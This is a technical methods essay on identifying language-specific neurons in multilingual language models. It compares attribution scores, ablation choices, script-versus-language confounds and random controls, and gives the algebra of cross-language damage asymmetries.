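estimated damage = −a × (1/m) Σ g(a × i/m), for i = 1 to m.

In this example, the estimate is 0.42 nats with five steps and 0.55 with ten, and it approaches 0.69 as the number of steps increases. Each step requires another backward pass.

The number of steps needed depends on what is being scored. Sun uses five, following earlier work, to score the connections between components. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) tested several scores on an interpretability benchmark that measures how much of a model's behavior survives when only the top-ranked parts keep their normal activations. Going from five steps to ten raised the average result for connections only from 1.56 to 1.61. For whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the same change raised it from 0.82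 to 1.30, and thirty steps brought no further gain.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** passes credit for an output back through the network layer by layer, keeping the total constant. RelP and AttnLRP are versions for transformers. Both still multiply an activation by a gradient, but they change the backward-pass rules where the ordinary gradient gives misleading credit. Arora and colleagues list the rules.

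- *Activation function.* A later SiLU neuron with an input of −1.28 outputs −0.28, which is the bottom of the curve. The slope there is zero, so an earlier neuron that pushed it to this point gets no credit. RelP uses the ratio of output to input, about 0.22, in place of the slope.
- *Normalisation.* Transformers repeatedly divide a token's vector by a measure of its own spread. RelP treats the divisor as a constant.
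- *Gates.* When two factors that both depend on the same input are multiplied, the ordinary gradient gives each of them full credit for the product. The modified rule gives each half.
- *Attention.* RelP treats the attention weights as fixed, so a neuron gets no credit for influencing which earlier tokens the model attends to. AttnLRP keeps that route at half strength.

These rules can matter as much as the choice between a plain and an integrated gradient. In the benchmark's test of heads and blocks, the plain gradient averaged 0.46, RelP 0.72 and AttnLRP 1.32. AttnLRP scored about the same as integrated gradients with ten steps but used a tenth as many backward passes. Letting credit flow through the attention weights in RelP raised its average only to 0.85, so freezing those weights explains only part of why it scored lower than AttnLRP.

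### How far the scores agree

Shilov and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between activation-based and gradient-based scores. They took the five highest-scoring neurons per layer at the last token of each of a million prompts and looked for groups that kept appearing together. They counted a group as explaining a new prompt if removing the group clearly changed the prediction, keeping it while removing nearly all other neurons in the same layers left the prediction almost intact, and removing all the neurons in those layers also changed the prediction. They repeated this procedure with eight scores and with a control that shuffled neurons between groups.

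| Score used to pick neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.94% |
| The same, with standardized activations | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction's lead over the second | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |
| Activation × length of the output row | 2.74% |
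| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardized activation alone | 2.53% |

None of the scores without a gradient beat the shuffled control. The score in the 2.74% row has the same formula as PLND for a feed-forward neuron at a single token. Including the output row improved on activation alone by 0.02 percentage points. The gradient alone did much better than the scores without a gradient, but much worse than the product. The third row is closest to the loss used in language studies.

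This is strong evidence that activation size is a poor guide to which neurons matter on a given prompt. It is weaker evidence against LAPE, which selects neurons by differences between languages rather than by large activations. Most of the prompts were in English, and the test did not measure whether any group of neurons mattered more for one language than another.

Shilov and colleagues also compared their score with a very different method. An earlier study had identified neurons that carry out addition in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B by learning which directions in the layer's activity control the answer. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28 neurons identified for plain addition and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays.

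Gradient-based scores agree well on the top-ranked neurons. In Pythia-1b, RelP and integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. All 18 neurons in Yao and colleagues' final circuit were in the top 35 of both rankings.

Two attribution scores can agree on the highest-ranked neurons but disagree on many of those further down the list. Yao and colleagues normally stopped the gradient from flowing through other feed-forward layers, so a neuron's score counted only effects that reached the output by other routes. When they let the gradient flow everywhere, 42 of the top 50 neurons stayed the same, but only 356 of the top 1,024 did. Their conclusion still held, and at the end of training the top 16 neurons accounted for 52% of the circuit's measured necessity under one score and 55% under the other. However, language studies often select hundreds or thousands of neurons, and a close match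 among the top 50 is weak evidence of agreement across a set of that size.

In the benchmark, agreement also depends on the task and on the size of the parts. Its "input×gradient" method is the same calculation as attribution patching. The main measure is how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains when only the top-ranked parts keep their normal activations, averaged over increasing numbers of parts. Higher scores are better, and they can exceed 1 because leaving out parts that work against the right answer can strengthen the preference.

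| Parts and task | Input×gradient | Integrated gradients | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, simple verb agreement | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| Heads and blocks, addition | 0.14 | 1.20 | 0.17 |
| Single neurons, simple verb agreement | 1.51 | 1.60 | 0.24 |
| Single neurons, addition | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 |

For whole heads and blocks, input×gradient did slightly worse than a random order on addition but matched integrated gradients on verb agreement. For single neurons, the two methods did almost equally well, both averaging a score of about 1.5 over the eight tasks tested. This is probably because changing one neuron affects the network only slightly, so input×gradient's linear approximation stays accurate, while replacing a whole block has a large effect.

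That is reassuring for researchers who rank language neurons by the plain gradient, since they work with single neurons. But these tasks involve choosing between two answers in English or arithmetic, and none measures the loss on ordinary text or compares languages.

### Redundancy and joint ablation

Even a perfect measurement of each neuron's individual effect would not determine which set to ablate. On the benchmark's twelve original combinations of task and model, Arora and colleagues also replaced heads and blocks one at a time to measure their actual effects. Rankings based on these measurements averaged about 1.15, below the 1.30 for integrated gradients. The test keeps or removes many parts at once, and their effects don't simply add up.

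Redundancy is one reason. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in six layers that make the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. They removed nearly all other neurons in those layers and tried every combination of the six. They measured the change in the prediction by KL divergence, which is zero if the next-token probabilities stay the same.

| Neurons removed from the group of six | Change in prediction |
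|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest and one other | 0.65 |
| Those two and a third | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Each of the six neurons looks useless when judged alone, but together they control the prediction. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the figure from 0.05 to 7.37. A score for individual neurons can easily rank that neuron far above each of the six, even if both groups are important to the model's predictions.

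Whether integrated gradients helps with redundant neurons depends on what changes along the path. In the version that Yao and colleagues used, one layer's activations change while the rest of the network keeps its original values, so a neuron's backup in another layer stays fully active and can keep the loss flat along the whole path. In the benchmark's version, the input to the whole network changes gradually. The neuron and its backup weaken together, and both can receive credit. Two studies that both report using integrated gradients may therefore treat redundant neurons very differently.

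Adding up neurons' individual effects can also overstate the damage from removing them together. If one neuron affects the output only by activating a second, both scores may include the same effect, and removing the second after the first changes nothing further. Yao and colleagues blocked the gradient through other feed-forward layers partly to avoid this double counting, but as a result their score undervalues neurons that work mainly through those layers.

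Arora and colleagues try to solve the problem by learning the ranking from joint removals. At every training step, their method picks a random number, keeps the normal activations of roughly that many top-ranked parts, and replaces those of the others. It then adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer. For single neurons, it averaged about 6.2 on the eight tasks, roughly four times the result of either gradient score. The comparison favors their method because they trained it on almost exactly what the benchmark measures. On a second measure, which rewards small sets that still give the right answer, integrated gradients did almost as well or slightly better.

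Redundancy alone could produce an asymmetry between languages. Suppose English and Chinese each depend on a group of neurons, but the English group has more backups. English neurons would get lower individual scores, so ablating a fixed number of top-ranked neurons might remove only part of the English group. The remaining neurons could keep English working, and English would seem to have no neurons of its own. Ablating more neurons might reverse the result, even with the same scoring method and model.

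Yao and colleagues therefore use their scores only to generate hypotheses, which they test by intervening on the neurons. Han and colleagues do the same. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, they ablated the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and measured accuracy on others. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on tasks in the same domain (such as language or social reasoning) and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

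## Selecting neurons, ablating them and ruling out other explanations

A ranking of neurons alone does not show whether Chinese is more localised than English. Which language looks more localised can also depend on the researcher's choice of how many neurons to ablate, which layers to take them from, which texts to use and what value to substitute for each activation. Even when an ablation clearly harms the model's Chinese more than its English, the neurons may not process the Chinese language in general. Neurons that handle Chinese characters, or that make the model write in Chinese, could produce the same result.

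### How many neurons, and from which layers

A threshold selects every neuron whose score passes a fixed value, so languages with more good candidates get larger sets. Although this seems reasonable, it makes ablation results harder to compare between languages, because ablating more neurons usually does more damage. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Namazifard and Galke, 2025) applied LAPE to six languages in four models and found more neurons for Persian and Danish than for English. If ablating the Persian set does more damage than ablating the English set, Persian may depend more heavily on its own neurons, or its set may do more damage simply because it is larger.

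A fixed budget selects the same number of neurons for every language, which can suit one language better than another. Suppose 500 neurons matter for Chinese and 2,000 for English. A budget of 500 covers all the Chinese neurons but only a quarter of the English ones. A budget of 2,000 adds 1,500 neurons to the Chinese set that have little to do with Chinese, and ablating them may damage the model's English. Repeating the ablation at several budgets shows whether the ranking of the languages depends on the budget.

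The budget can apply to the whole model or to each layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, so 1% means either about 4,588 neurons anywhere in the model or 143 in every layer. A whole-model budget selects more neurons from the layers with the most extreme scores. Namazifard and Galke found most of this model's language neurons in the upper layers, while LLaMA-2 7B had a second peak near the bottom. The distribution across layers is informative only if scores are comparable between layers. If the score grows with activation size, most of the selected neurons could come from a layer with large activations.

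A per-layer budget avoids that problem but selects 143 neurons even from layers that have no useful ones. The choice can affect selectivity, since ablating Zhao and colleagues' Chinese neurons in Vicuna's early layers did not harm its English, but ablating those in the middle layers did. If the English and Chinese sets come from different depths, the comparison is partly between layers.

### Which texts to use

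Among hundreds of thousands of neurons, some will score highly on any sample by luck. Wu and colleagues measured this effect for neurons that respond to single concepts, such as a city. They used d′, the gap between a neuron's average activation with and without the concept, divided by the spread of its activations. In one representative model, d′ fell from about 6 on the texts used for selection to about 2 on new texts. Several concepts scored below a baseline built from made-up concepts.

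Gradient×activation has a similar risk because it picks the neurons that seem to lower the loss on particular tokens. Measuring the damage from ablation on those same tokens will tend to exaggerate it, especially for a language with little selection text. Using separate texts for selection and measurement removes this bias but leaves less text for each. In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) selected neurons for 18 languages on one part of FLORES-200, with about 30,000 words per language, and measured perplexity on another part.

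FLORES-200 is a parallel corpus, meaning that it has the same sentences in every language. With such texts, researchers won't mistake a neuron that responds to Chinese politics or place names for a Chinese-language neuron just because the Chinese texts mention these things more often. They could make that mistake with unrelated texts, such as each language's Wikipedia.

Namazifard and Galke's results suggest that the mistake could be common. They applied the LAPE formula to proverbs, survey statements, fairy tales and other texts from six cultures to find "culture neurons". On average, about 43% of these were also among the neurons LAPE had selected for the culture's language on Wikipedia. But the overlap could also mean that some culture neurons are just language neurons, since at least some of the cultural texts are in the culture's own language (one German item reads "Familie ist wichtig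 in meinem Leben").

Parallel corpora are small, however, and translations can carry over wording from the source language. They also have to be split so that if a Chinese sentence is in the selection set, its English translation isn't in the test set. A reasonable compromise is to select neurons on large unrelated corpora and measure the damage from ablating them on parallel sentences.

### Zero, mean or swapped activations

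Setting a neuron's activation to zero requires no reference text and removes exactly what the neuron adds to its layer's output. But the activation may never be zero on ordinary text, and zeroing thousands of neurons at once can give later layers an input unlike anything in training. Some of the damage may then come from this unusual input rather than from the loss of anything the model uses to process the language.

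Setting a neuron to zero may not even switch it off, because zero is an increase for a neuron whose activation is usually negative. Rahmanisa and colleagues gave three small models incomplete factual sentences in Indonesian and replaced the activations of another language's neurons. They counted how often this made the answer in the other language more likely relative to the Indonesian answer, which should rarely happen if the neurons are switched off. The table gives the range across the three models for replacement with zero and with a low value, the 10th percentile of the neuron's activations.

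| Neurons replaced | Set to zero | Set to the 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| English | 84–100% | 5–34% |
| French | 60–86% | 8–17% |
| Chinese | 14–49% | 1–10% |
| Russian | 3–19% | 0–2% |

Zeroing the English neurons pushed the models *towards* English nearly every time, while zeroing the Chinese neurons usually pushed them away from Chinese. If zeroing the English neurons also pushes the models towards English on Chinese text, it will raise the Chinese loss and make the English neurons look less selective than they are. The pattern may be partly due to Indonesian, though, since most of the languages with high figures share its alphabet.

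Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, also argue that setting neurons to zero is a poor way to deactivate them. They report that zeroing barely affected task performance, while setting neurons to the 10th percentile of their activations clearly lowered it. Their results on XQuAD, a question-answering test, support this for only one of their two neuron selection methods. The table shows the change in the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over three languages and two models.

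| How they selected the neurons | Set to zero | Set to the 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| LAPE | −20 points | −18 points |
| How often activations exceed a 90th-percentile threshold | −1 point | −24 points |

Zeroing the neurons selected with LAPE lowered the score in all six combinations of language and model. Whether setting neurons to zero turns them off therefore depends on which neurons the researcher selected.

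An average is closer to what later layers normally receive, but its effect depends on which text it is computed from. Replacing a neuron's activations on Chinese text with its Chinese average removes the variation between tokens but keeps the overall level, so a neuron that only signals that the text is Chinese would still work. The distribution-aware method uses the average over other languages, which removes that signal too.

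Swapping goes further by replacing a neuron's activation on English text with its average activation on one other language, such as Hindi. This is a good test of whether the difference between the two languages affects the model's predictions. But it adds a Hindi signal as well as removing an English one, and either change could raise the loss.

### Script instead of language

English and Chinese differ in writing system as well as language, so a neuron that responds to Chinese characters will look like one that responds to the Chinese language. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by romanising text (rewriting it in Latin letters). They ran LAPE separately on the original and romanised versions of parallel sentences in eleven languages, including Hindi, Russian and Chinese. If a neuron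 responds to Hindi as a language, LAPE should select it in both runs.

Most neurons selected for a language in its original script were not selected when the text was romanised. The Jaccard similarity between the two sets, which is the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either, averaged about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. Shuffling the words in each sentence, by contrast, left a similarity of about 0.60. The romanised texts also shared almost no neurons with English, so the models were not just treating them as English.

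The overlap may be low because the models can't read romanised text. Verma and colleagues checked this by having the models translate romanised text into English and scoring how close the meaning was to a reference translation. For Russian, Llama-3-8B scored 0.75 from the original script and 0.67 from Latin letters, so unfamiliarity with romanised text explains little of the low overlap. For Chinese, the score fell from 0.69 to 0.29, so the overlap may well be low because the model doesn't recognise romanised Chinese. LAPE could also account for some of the change. Every language in the romanised run used Latin letters, so a Hindi neuron's entropy could rise because of how it fired on the other languages.

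The researchers then ablated two groups of neurons by swapping in their average activations from the other language, using English averages on Hindi text and Hindi averages on English text. The table gives perplexity after the ablation divided by perplexity before it.

| Model and text | Neurons found only in the original script | Neurons found in both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, English | 1.50 | 0.95 |
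| Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi | 0.31 | 1.05 |
| Llama-3-8B, English | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B, Hindi | 7.74 | 1.06 |

Random neurons gave ratios between 0.95 and 1.00. When the researchers read the small model's output, they found that it had often switched from Hindi to fluent English, which it predicts with higher probability, when continuing the prompt. Its ratio of 0.31 is therefore not evidence that it had become much better at Hindi. They attribute the sharp rise in the larger model to switches into other languages, such as Bengali.

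That explanation works only if the study measured perplexity on text the model had generated. On fixed Hindi text, a switch to English would make the Hindi words less likely and raise perplexity. Damage tables should therefore use fixed text. The study also reports using the same part of its corpus to select and test neurons, so the exact ratios may not carry over to new sentences. Even so, the script-bound neurons had a much larger effect than the others in both models, though not always in the same direction.

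Because English and Chinese use different scripts, many "Chinese neurons" may be neurons for Chinese characters. The model may still need them to process ordinary written Chinese, but "language-specific" would then be too broad a label. One check is to repeat the ablation on romanised Chinese, provided the model can process it. Another is to compare languages that share a script, such as English and French.

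### Choosing the output language

In a related test, Verma and colleagues zeroed the neurons that LAPE had found for Hindi in both normal and shuffled word order. One prompt was a Hindi sentence about a footballer who had played 49 games for his club. Llama-3.2-1B switched to English but kept some of the content, continuing with a sentence about a "49-year-old Spaniard".

Such a switch can account for a large rise in loss. Suppose a model gives 80% of its probability to Chinese tokens at some position, including 40% to the correct one. After an ablation, it gives only 10% to Chinese tokens, including 5% to the correct one, and the loss rises from 0.92 to 3.00 nats. The model has become less likely to write Chinese, but it chooses among Chinese tokens as well as before, because the correct token still has half of the Chinese probability.

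In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) investigated where models determine the output language and where they determine the content. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction but badly in another, such as Hindi to English and Kashmiri to Chinese. They recorded the model's vector at the last token of the successful prompt and copied it into the failing run, one layer at a time. They compared this *matched* patch with a *shuffled* patch from a different sentence and a *mean* patch averaged over all the successful prompts. Only the matched patch carries the sentence's content, so any effect that all three share must come from something other than that content.

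The table shows the results for Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 34 layers. The translation columns give the gain in chrF++, a score of similarity to the correct English translation, when the successful prompt asked for English and the failing prompt asked for another language. The last column comes from a reading test with four options per question, where guessing scores 0.25.

| Patch | Translation gain, layer 15 | Translation gain, layer 16 | Reading accuracy, layer 17 |
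|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 | 0.71 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 | 0.26 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 | 0.24 |

At layer 16, a vector from the wrong sentence helped as much as one from the right sentence, because it switched the output to English. Content began to transfer at layer 17. In the reading test, accuracy with the matched patch rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17, while accuracy with the other two patches stayed near chance. When the successful and failing prompts both asked for the same language, the matched patch at layer 17 improved the translation by 1.8 points, and the shuffled patch made it worse by 2.4 points.

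When the successful prompt asked for a language other than English, the switch mostly came later, at layers 22 to 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in two other models.

| Model | Switch to English | Content | Final non-English language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B (34 layers) | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (32 layers) | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The first two stages are less distinct in Llama, because the switch to English builds up over several layers and the matched patch is already slightly better at layer 13. The evidence for the last stage is also weaker. Patching between closely related languages in Gemma rarely changed the output language, with success rates of 12% for Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish and 8% for Ukrainian and Russian.

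These experiments replace a whole vector at one token, so they do not identify individual neurons. A signal may also take effect at a different layer from the one that computes it. But the experiments make it plausible that many "Chinese neurons" in late layers help set the output language. In Llama-3.1-8B, the language neurons that Namazifard and Galke found are mostly in the upper layers, roughly where the model selects a language other than English.

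Researchers can check for this by recalculating the loss with probabilities that cover only Chinese tokens, as in the example above. They can also use a reading test with single-letter answers. If the ablation lowers accuracy on Chinese passages, it has damaged more than the model's ability to write Chinese.

### General importance and random controls

Ablating "Chinese neurons" may damage Chinese simply because every language needs those neurons. Most studies therefore include a random control, which ablates the same number of random neurons, ideally from the same layers. If ablating the selected neurons does far more damage, the number of neurons can't explain the difference. But most neurons matter little, so ablating any set of generally important neurons would also do more damage than ablating a random set. A stricter control would use random neurons that match the selected ones in average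 activation or in effect on the loss over all languages.

One random set of control neurons is not enough, as Verma and colleagues' results for Gemma-2-2B show. They drew their controls from the whole model instead of matching layers. On Chinese text, ablating one control set reduced perplexity to 0.15 times its normal value, while ablating another raised it to 3.15 times. In the first comparison, ablating the selected neurons reduced perplexity to 0.84 times its normal value, so it appears harmful only because ablating the random neurons reduced perplexity even more. The difference is highly statistically significant, but the test compares results over 100 texts and does not measure how much results vary between random control sets.

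A damage matrix tests general importance more directly. Namazifard and Galke set each culture's neurons to zero in turn and measured the change in perplexity on separate texts from all six cultures. In all four models, the damage fell mainly on the culture whose neurons they had ablated, with minimal effects on the others. Ablating random neurons also had minimal effects. Ablating generally important neurons would have damaged performance on all six cultures, so this is good evidence that general importance doesn't explain the results.

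It is weaker evidence that the neurons serve culture rather than language. To separate the two, Namazifard and Galke removed from each culture's set the neurons that LAPE had assigned to its language. The remaining "pure" culture neurons averaged 57% of the original sets and accounted for about 76% of the damage in Llama-3.1-8B. But LAPE keeps only the neurons with the lowest 1% of entropies. A language neuron just outside that cut-off would count as a pure culture neuron, and ablating it would also damage mainly its own column, because the texts differ in language as well as culture. Testing the neurons on English texts about Chinese culture would help distinguish culture neurons from language neurons.

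### Why strengthening the neurons rarely helps

If Hindi neurons help a model with Hindi, strengthening them might improve its performance. Mondal and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model. They trained each model on a task in English and tested it in another language, setting that language's neurons to their average or 90th-percentile activation during the test.

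The results were mostly flat or negative. On XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, setting LAPE's neurons in Llama to their averages changed accuracy from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese, from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi and from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu. On XQuAD, the outcome sometimes depended on the selection method. Setting LAPE's Chinese neurons to their averages lowered Llama's share of exactly correct answers from 56% to 10%, while doing the same with the percentile method's neurons raised it to 61%. Training the language neurons didn't help either, and training random neurons gave similar results.

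This is good evidence that setting language neurons to a fixed level is not a reliable way to improve a model's performance in a weaker language. It is much weaker evidence about localisation. Ablation tests whether a model needs the neurons, while strengthening them tests whether their activations are too low, and a model may be poor at Hindi for other reasons, such as a limited vocabulary. The intervention is also partly an ablation, since holding a neuron at its average removes its variation from token to token, which Mondal and colleagues suggest carries information the task needs.

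Their ablation results are more relevant to localisation. Zeroing LAPE's neurons lowered XQuAD scores by about 20 points but XNLI scores by only about one. This difference would make sense if the neurons mainly control the output language, because XQuAD requires an answer in the target language, while XNLI requires only choosing a label. The experiment did not test that explanation. It also did not zero one language's neurons and test the model on another language, so it cannot show whether the neurons are selective for one language.

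Rahmanisa and colleagues raised the neurons selected with LAPE to a high activation in six models and measured accuracy on two tests of commonsense reasoning. Average accuracy changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 points when they raised the neurons of the test's own language, and fell by 1.4 to 7.2 points when they raised those of another language. This difference is some evidence that the neurons are specific to their languages.

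### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The language with more selected neurons suffers more damage | Unequal sets | Use equal budgets of several sizes |
| Damage shrinks on new texts | Selection by luck | Select and test on separate texts |
| Zeroing does nothing, or pushes the model towards the neurons' language | The neurons normally sit at or below zero | Use a low percentile or the average over other languages |
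| Perplexity falls sharply after ablation | The model has switched language in the text it generates | Measure loss on fixed text and read the output |
| Damage disappears on romanised text | The neurons track script | Confirm that the model can read the romanised text, and compare languages that share a script |
| Loss rises but single-letter answers stay correct | The neurons set the output language | Recalculate the loss over tokens of the tested language |
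| Every language suffers | The neurons are generally important | Measure damage in all languages and match controls on overall effect |
| Random controls disagree widely | Too few draws, or neurons from different layers | Repeat the draw many times within the same layers |

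## Computing the asymmetry between two languages

To put the two-by-two damage table into algebra, write D(s, t) for the rise in loss on language t after ablating set s, so D(zh, en) is the damage to English from ablating the Chinese neurons. The two selectivities are

Chinese selectivity = D(zh, zh) − D(zh, en)

English selectivity = D(en, en) − D(en, zh)

and their sum is the interaction:

interaction = D(zh, zh) + D(en, en) − D(zh, en) − D(en, zh)

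### What the asymmetry measures

The following derivation does not come from a published study, but it only rearranges the definitions.

asymmetry = [D(zh, zh) − D(zh, en)] − [D(en, en) − D(en, zh)]

= [D(zh, zh) + D(en, zh)] − [D(zh, en) + D(en, en)]

In the second line, the first bracket is the total damage to Chinese across both ablations, and the second is the total damage to English. The asymmetry therefore measures which language is damaged more, regardless of which neurons cause the damage. If a researcher accidentally swapped the labels on the Chinese and English neurons, the interaction would change sign but the asymmetry would stay the same.

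Even random neurons can produce an asymmetry. Suppose two random sets of neurons each do 1.0 nats of damage to Chinese and 0.4 to English. If we label one set Chinese and the other English, their selectivities are 0.6 and −0.6. The interaction is zero, as it should be, but the asymmetry is +1.2.

The same algebra gives a test for a double dissociation. The Chinese selectivity is half of (interaction + asymmetry), and the English selectivity is half of (interaction − asymmetry). Both are positive only if the interaction is larger than the absolute value of the asymmetry.

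### The same interaction with opposite asymmetries

Suppose a researcher ranks a model's neurons with one score and measures these rises in loss, in nats per token. The numbers in all the damage tables in this section are invented.

| | Chinese text | English text |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese neurons ablated | 5 | 1 |
| English neurons ablated | 3 | 3 |

The selectivities are 4 for Chinese and 0 for English, so the interaction is 4 and the asymmetry is +4. The column totals, 8 and 4, give the same asymmetry. The obvious interpretation is that Chinese is localised and English is not.

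The researcher then ranks the same model's neurons with a different score and ablates the new sets.

| | Chinese text | English text |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese neurons ablated | 2 | 1.5 |
| English neurons ablated | 1 | 4 |

The selectivities are now 0.5 and 3. The interaction has hardly changed, at 3.5, but the asymmetry is −2.5, so English looks like the more localised language. Two studies could therefore agree that a model has language-specific neurons but disagree about which language has the more selective ones.

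The English neurons in the first table have a selectivity of zero because ablating them damages Chinese as much as English. The damage to English is 3 nats, three times as much as ablating the Chinese neurons causes, so the English neurons clearly matter for English. A set that did no damage to either language would also have a selectivity of zero, but that would suggest that the search for English neurons had failed. Readers can tell these cases apart only if a study reports all four damage figures.

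### Fragile languages and random controls

A model may predict one language less robustly than another, so that almost any ablation harms its predictions in the first language more. Suppose that ablating either language's neurons disrupts that language by 2 units and the other by 1, so that the two sets of neurons are symmetrical. Suppose also that each unit of disruption raises the loss by 2 nats in Chinese but only 1 nat in English.

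| | Chinese text | English text |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese neurons ablated | 4 | 1 |
| English neurons ablated | 2 | 2 |

The selectivities are 3 and 0, much like those in the first table, although the languages differ only in how strongly their losses react.

Subtracting a random control removes some of this effect. If both sets have the same size and come from the same layers, one random set R can serve as the control for both, and each figure becomes D(s, t) − D(R, t). This leaves the interaction unchanged and lowers the asymmetry by 2 × [D(R, zh) − D(R, en)]. For the two random sets above, a control that also does damage of 1.0 in Chinese and 0.4 in English lowers the asymmetry by 1.2, to zero, which is the correct value for random sets.

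Subtraction works there because every set does the same extra damage to Chinese. It fails when the extra damage grows with the disruption, as in the last table. A random set that disrupts both languages by 0.1 units would do 0.2 nats of damage to Chinese and 0.1 to English, so subtracting that damage would lower the asymmetry only from 3 to 2.8. Disrupting random neurons usually does little damage, so the asymmetry a study reports after subtracting its control can still be mostly due to fragility.

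Dividing by the control works better in this example. The Chinese neurons then score 20 on Chinese and 10 on English, the English neurons score 20 on English and 10 on Chinese, and the asymmetry disappears. However, small errors in a divisor of 0.1 change the result a lot, so this approach needs a control that does substantial damage. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* also ablated a shared core of parameters, which broadly disrupted the models' language prediction. A milder version of that ablation could measure how fragile each language is.

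### Units of damage

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose an ablation raises the total loss on a Chinese sentence by 12 nats. The increase is 2 nats per token if the tokenizer splits the sentence into six tokens, but 1 nat per token if it produces twelve. The model's prediction of the whole sentence has worsened by the same amount in both cases.

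The choice of unit can reverse an asymmetry even within one model. In the table for the second score, suppose the English test sentences average 10 tokens and their Chinese translations 20, as might happen if the tokenizer's vocabulary has few Chinese words. The damage per sentence is then as follows.

| | Chinese text | English text |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese neurons ablated | 40 | 15 |
| English neurons ablated | 20 | 40 |

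The selectivities are 25 and 20, and the asymmetry is +5 instead of −2.5. The model, neurons and texts are all the same.

With parallel text, damage per sentence is a reasonable way to compare languages, because both versions of a sentence express the same content. Damage per byte also removes the dependence on the tokenizer and is useful for comparing different models on the same text. It is less neutral between languages, because UTF-8, the usual encoding, stores an English letter in one byte and most Chinese characters in three. Researchers who use it should also report how many bytes the text takes in each language.

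A related choice is whether to compare absolute or relative changes in loss. If the Chinese loss rises from 4 to 5 nats and the English loss from 2 to 3, both rise by 1 nat, but the Chinese loss rises by 25% and the English loss by 50%. Neither measure is always right, so it makes sense to report both.

Subtracting perplexities exaggerates the damage to whichever language the model already predicted worse. In this example, perplexity rises from about 55 to 148 for Chinese and from 7.4 to 20 for English. Both grow by a factor of 2.7, but the increase is 94 points for Chinese and 13 for English. Le and Li use benchmark scores, which have a different problem. If a model is already close to chance in a language, its accuracy can't fall much further.

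### Interactions that depend on the scale

The interaction is more stable than the asymmetry in these examples, but it can also depend on the scale. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example. On a 100 km trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Both changes add 10 km/h, so whether the benefit depends on the starting speed is partly a matter of whether it is measured in speed or time.

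Damage tables have the same problem.

| | Chinese text | English text |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese neurons ablated | 3 | 1 |
| English neurons ablated | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Two overall differences are enough to explain the table, including its interaction of +1. Ablating the Chinese neurons does exactly twice as much damage to both languages as ablating the English neurons, and either ablation damages Chinese three times as much as English. The +1 therefore doesn't establish that the ablations mostly hurt their own languages. If the researcher takes the logarithm of each figure, so that equal ratios become equal differences, the interaction is zero.

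In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) described this problem in memory research. He imagined an experiment in which the rates of correct answers suggest that people forget faster in one condition than in another. He considered four possible curves relating the quality of a memory to the chance of a correct answer. The difference in forgetting remained with two of the curves, disappeared with the third, and reversed with the fourth.

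Crossover interactions are the ones that remain under any such change of scale. A damage table has a crossover if the more damaged language differs between the two rows, or if the more damaging set of neurons differs between the two columns. The tables for the two scores both have one. The table with figures of 3, 1, 1.5 and 0.5 does not, because Chinese is the more damaged language in both rows and the Chinese neurons are the more damaging set in both columns.

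Wagenmakers and colleagues also describe borderline cases, in which one difference is exactly zero. For example, the English neurons might appear to do no damage to either language, while the Chinese neurons damage both. Such an interaction is independent of the scale only if the English difference really is zero, and failing to find a significant difference does not establish that. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant interactions in one year of a psychology journal and classified only four as clear crossovers.

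### Double dissociation by rows and by columns

Neuropsychologists have long worried that one ability may simply be more fragile than another. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, describes an early example from Karl Lashley's work with rats. Damage to more than 15% of the cortex, wherever it occurred, disrupted the rats' ability to run a complex maze, while a simpler maze habit survived damage to as much as 50%. The same damage could therefore disrupt one habit and spare the other, even if both relied on the same tissue.

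In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed double dissociation as a way around this problem, using vision and touch as his example.

Davies also distinguishes *localisation*, whether a function depends on one area and not others, from *dedication*, whether an area serves one function and not others. The two are easy to confuse in language studies. Selectivity measures dedication because it compares the two languages within a row of the damage table. Measuring localisation requires comparing the two sets of neurons within a column.

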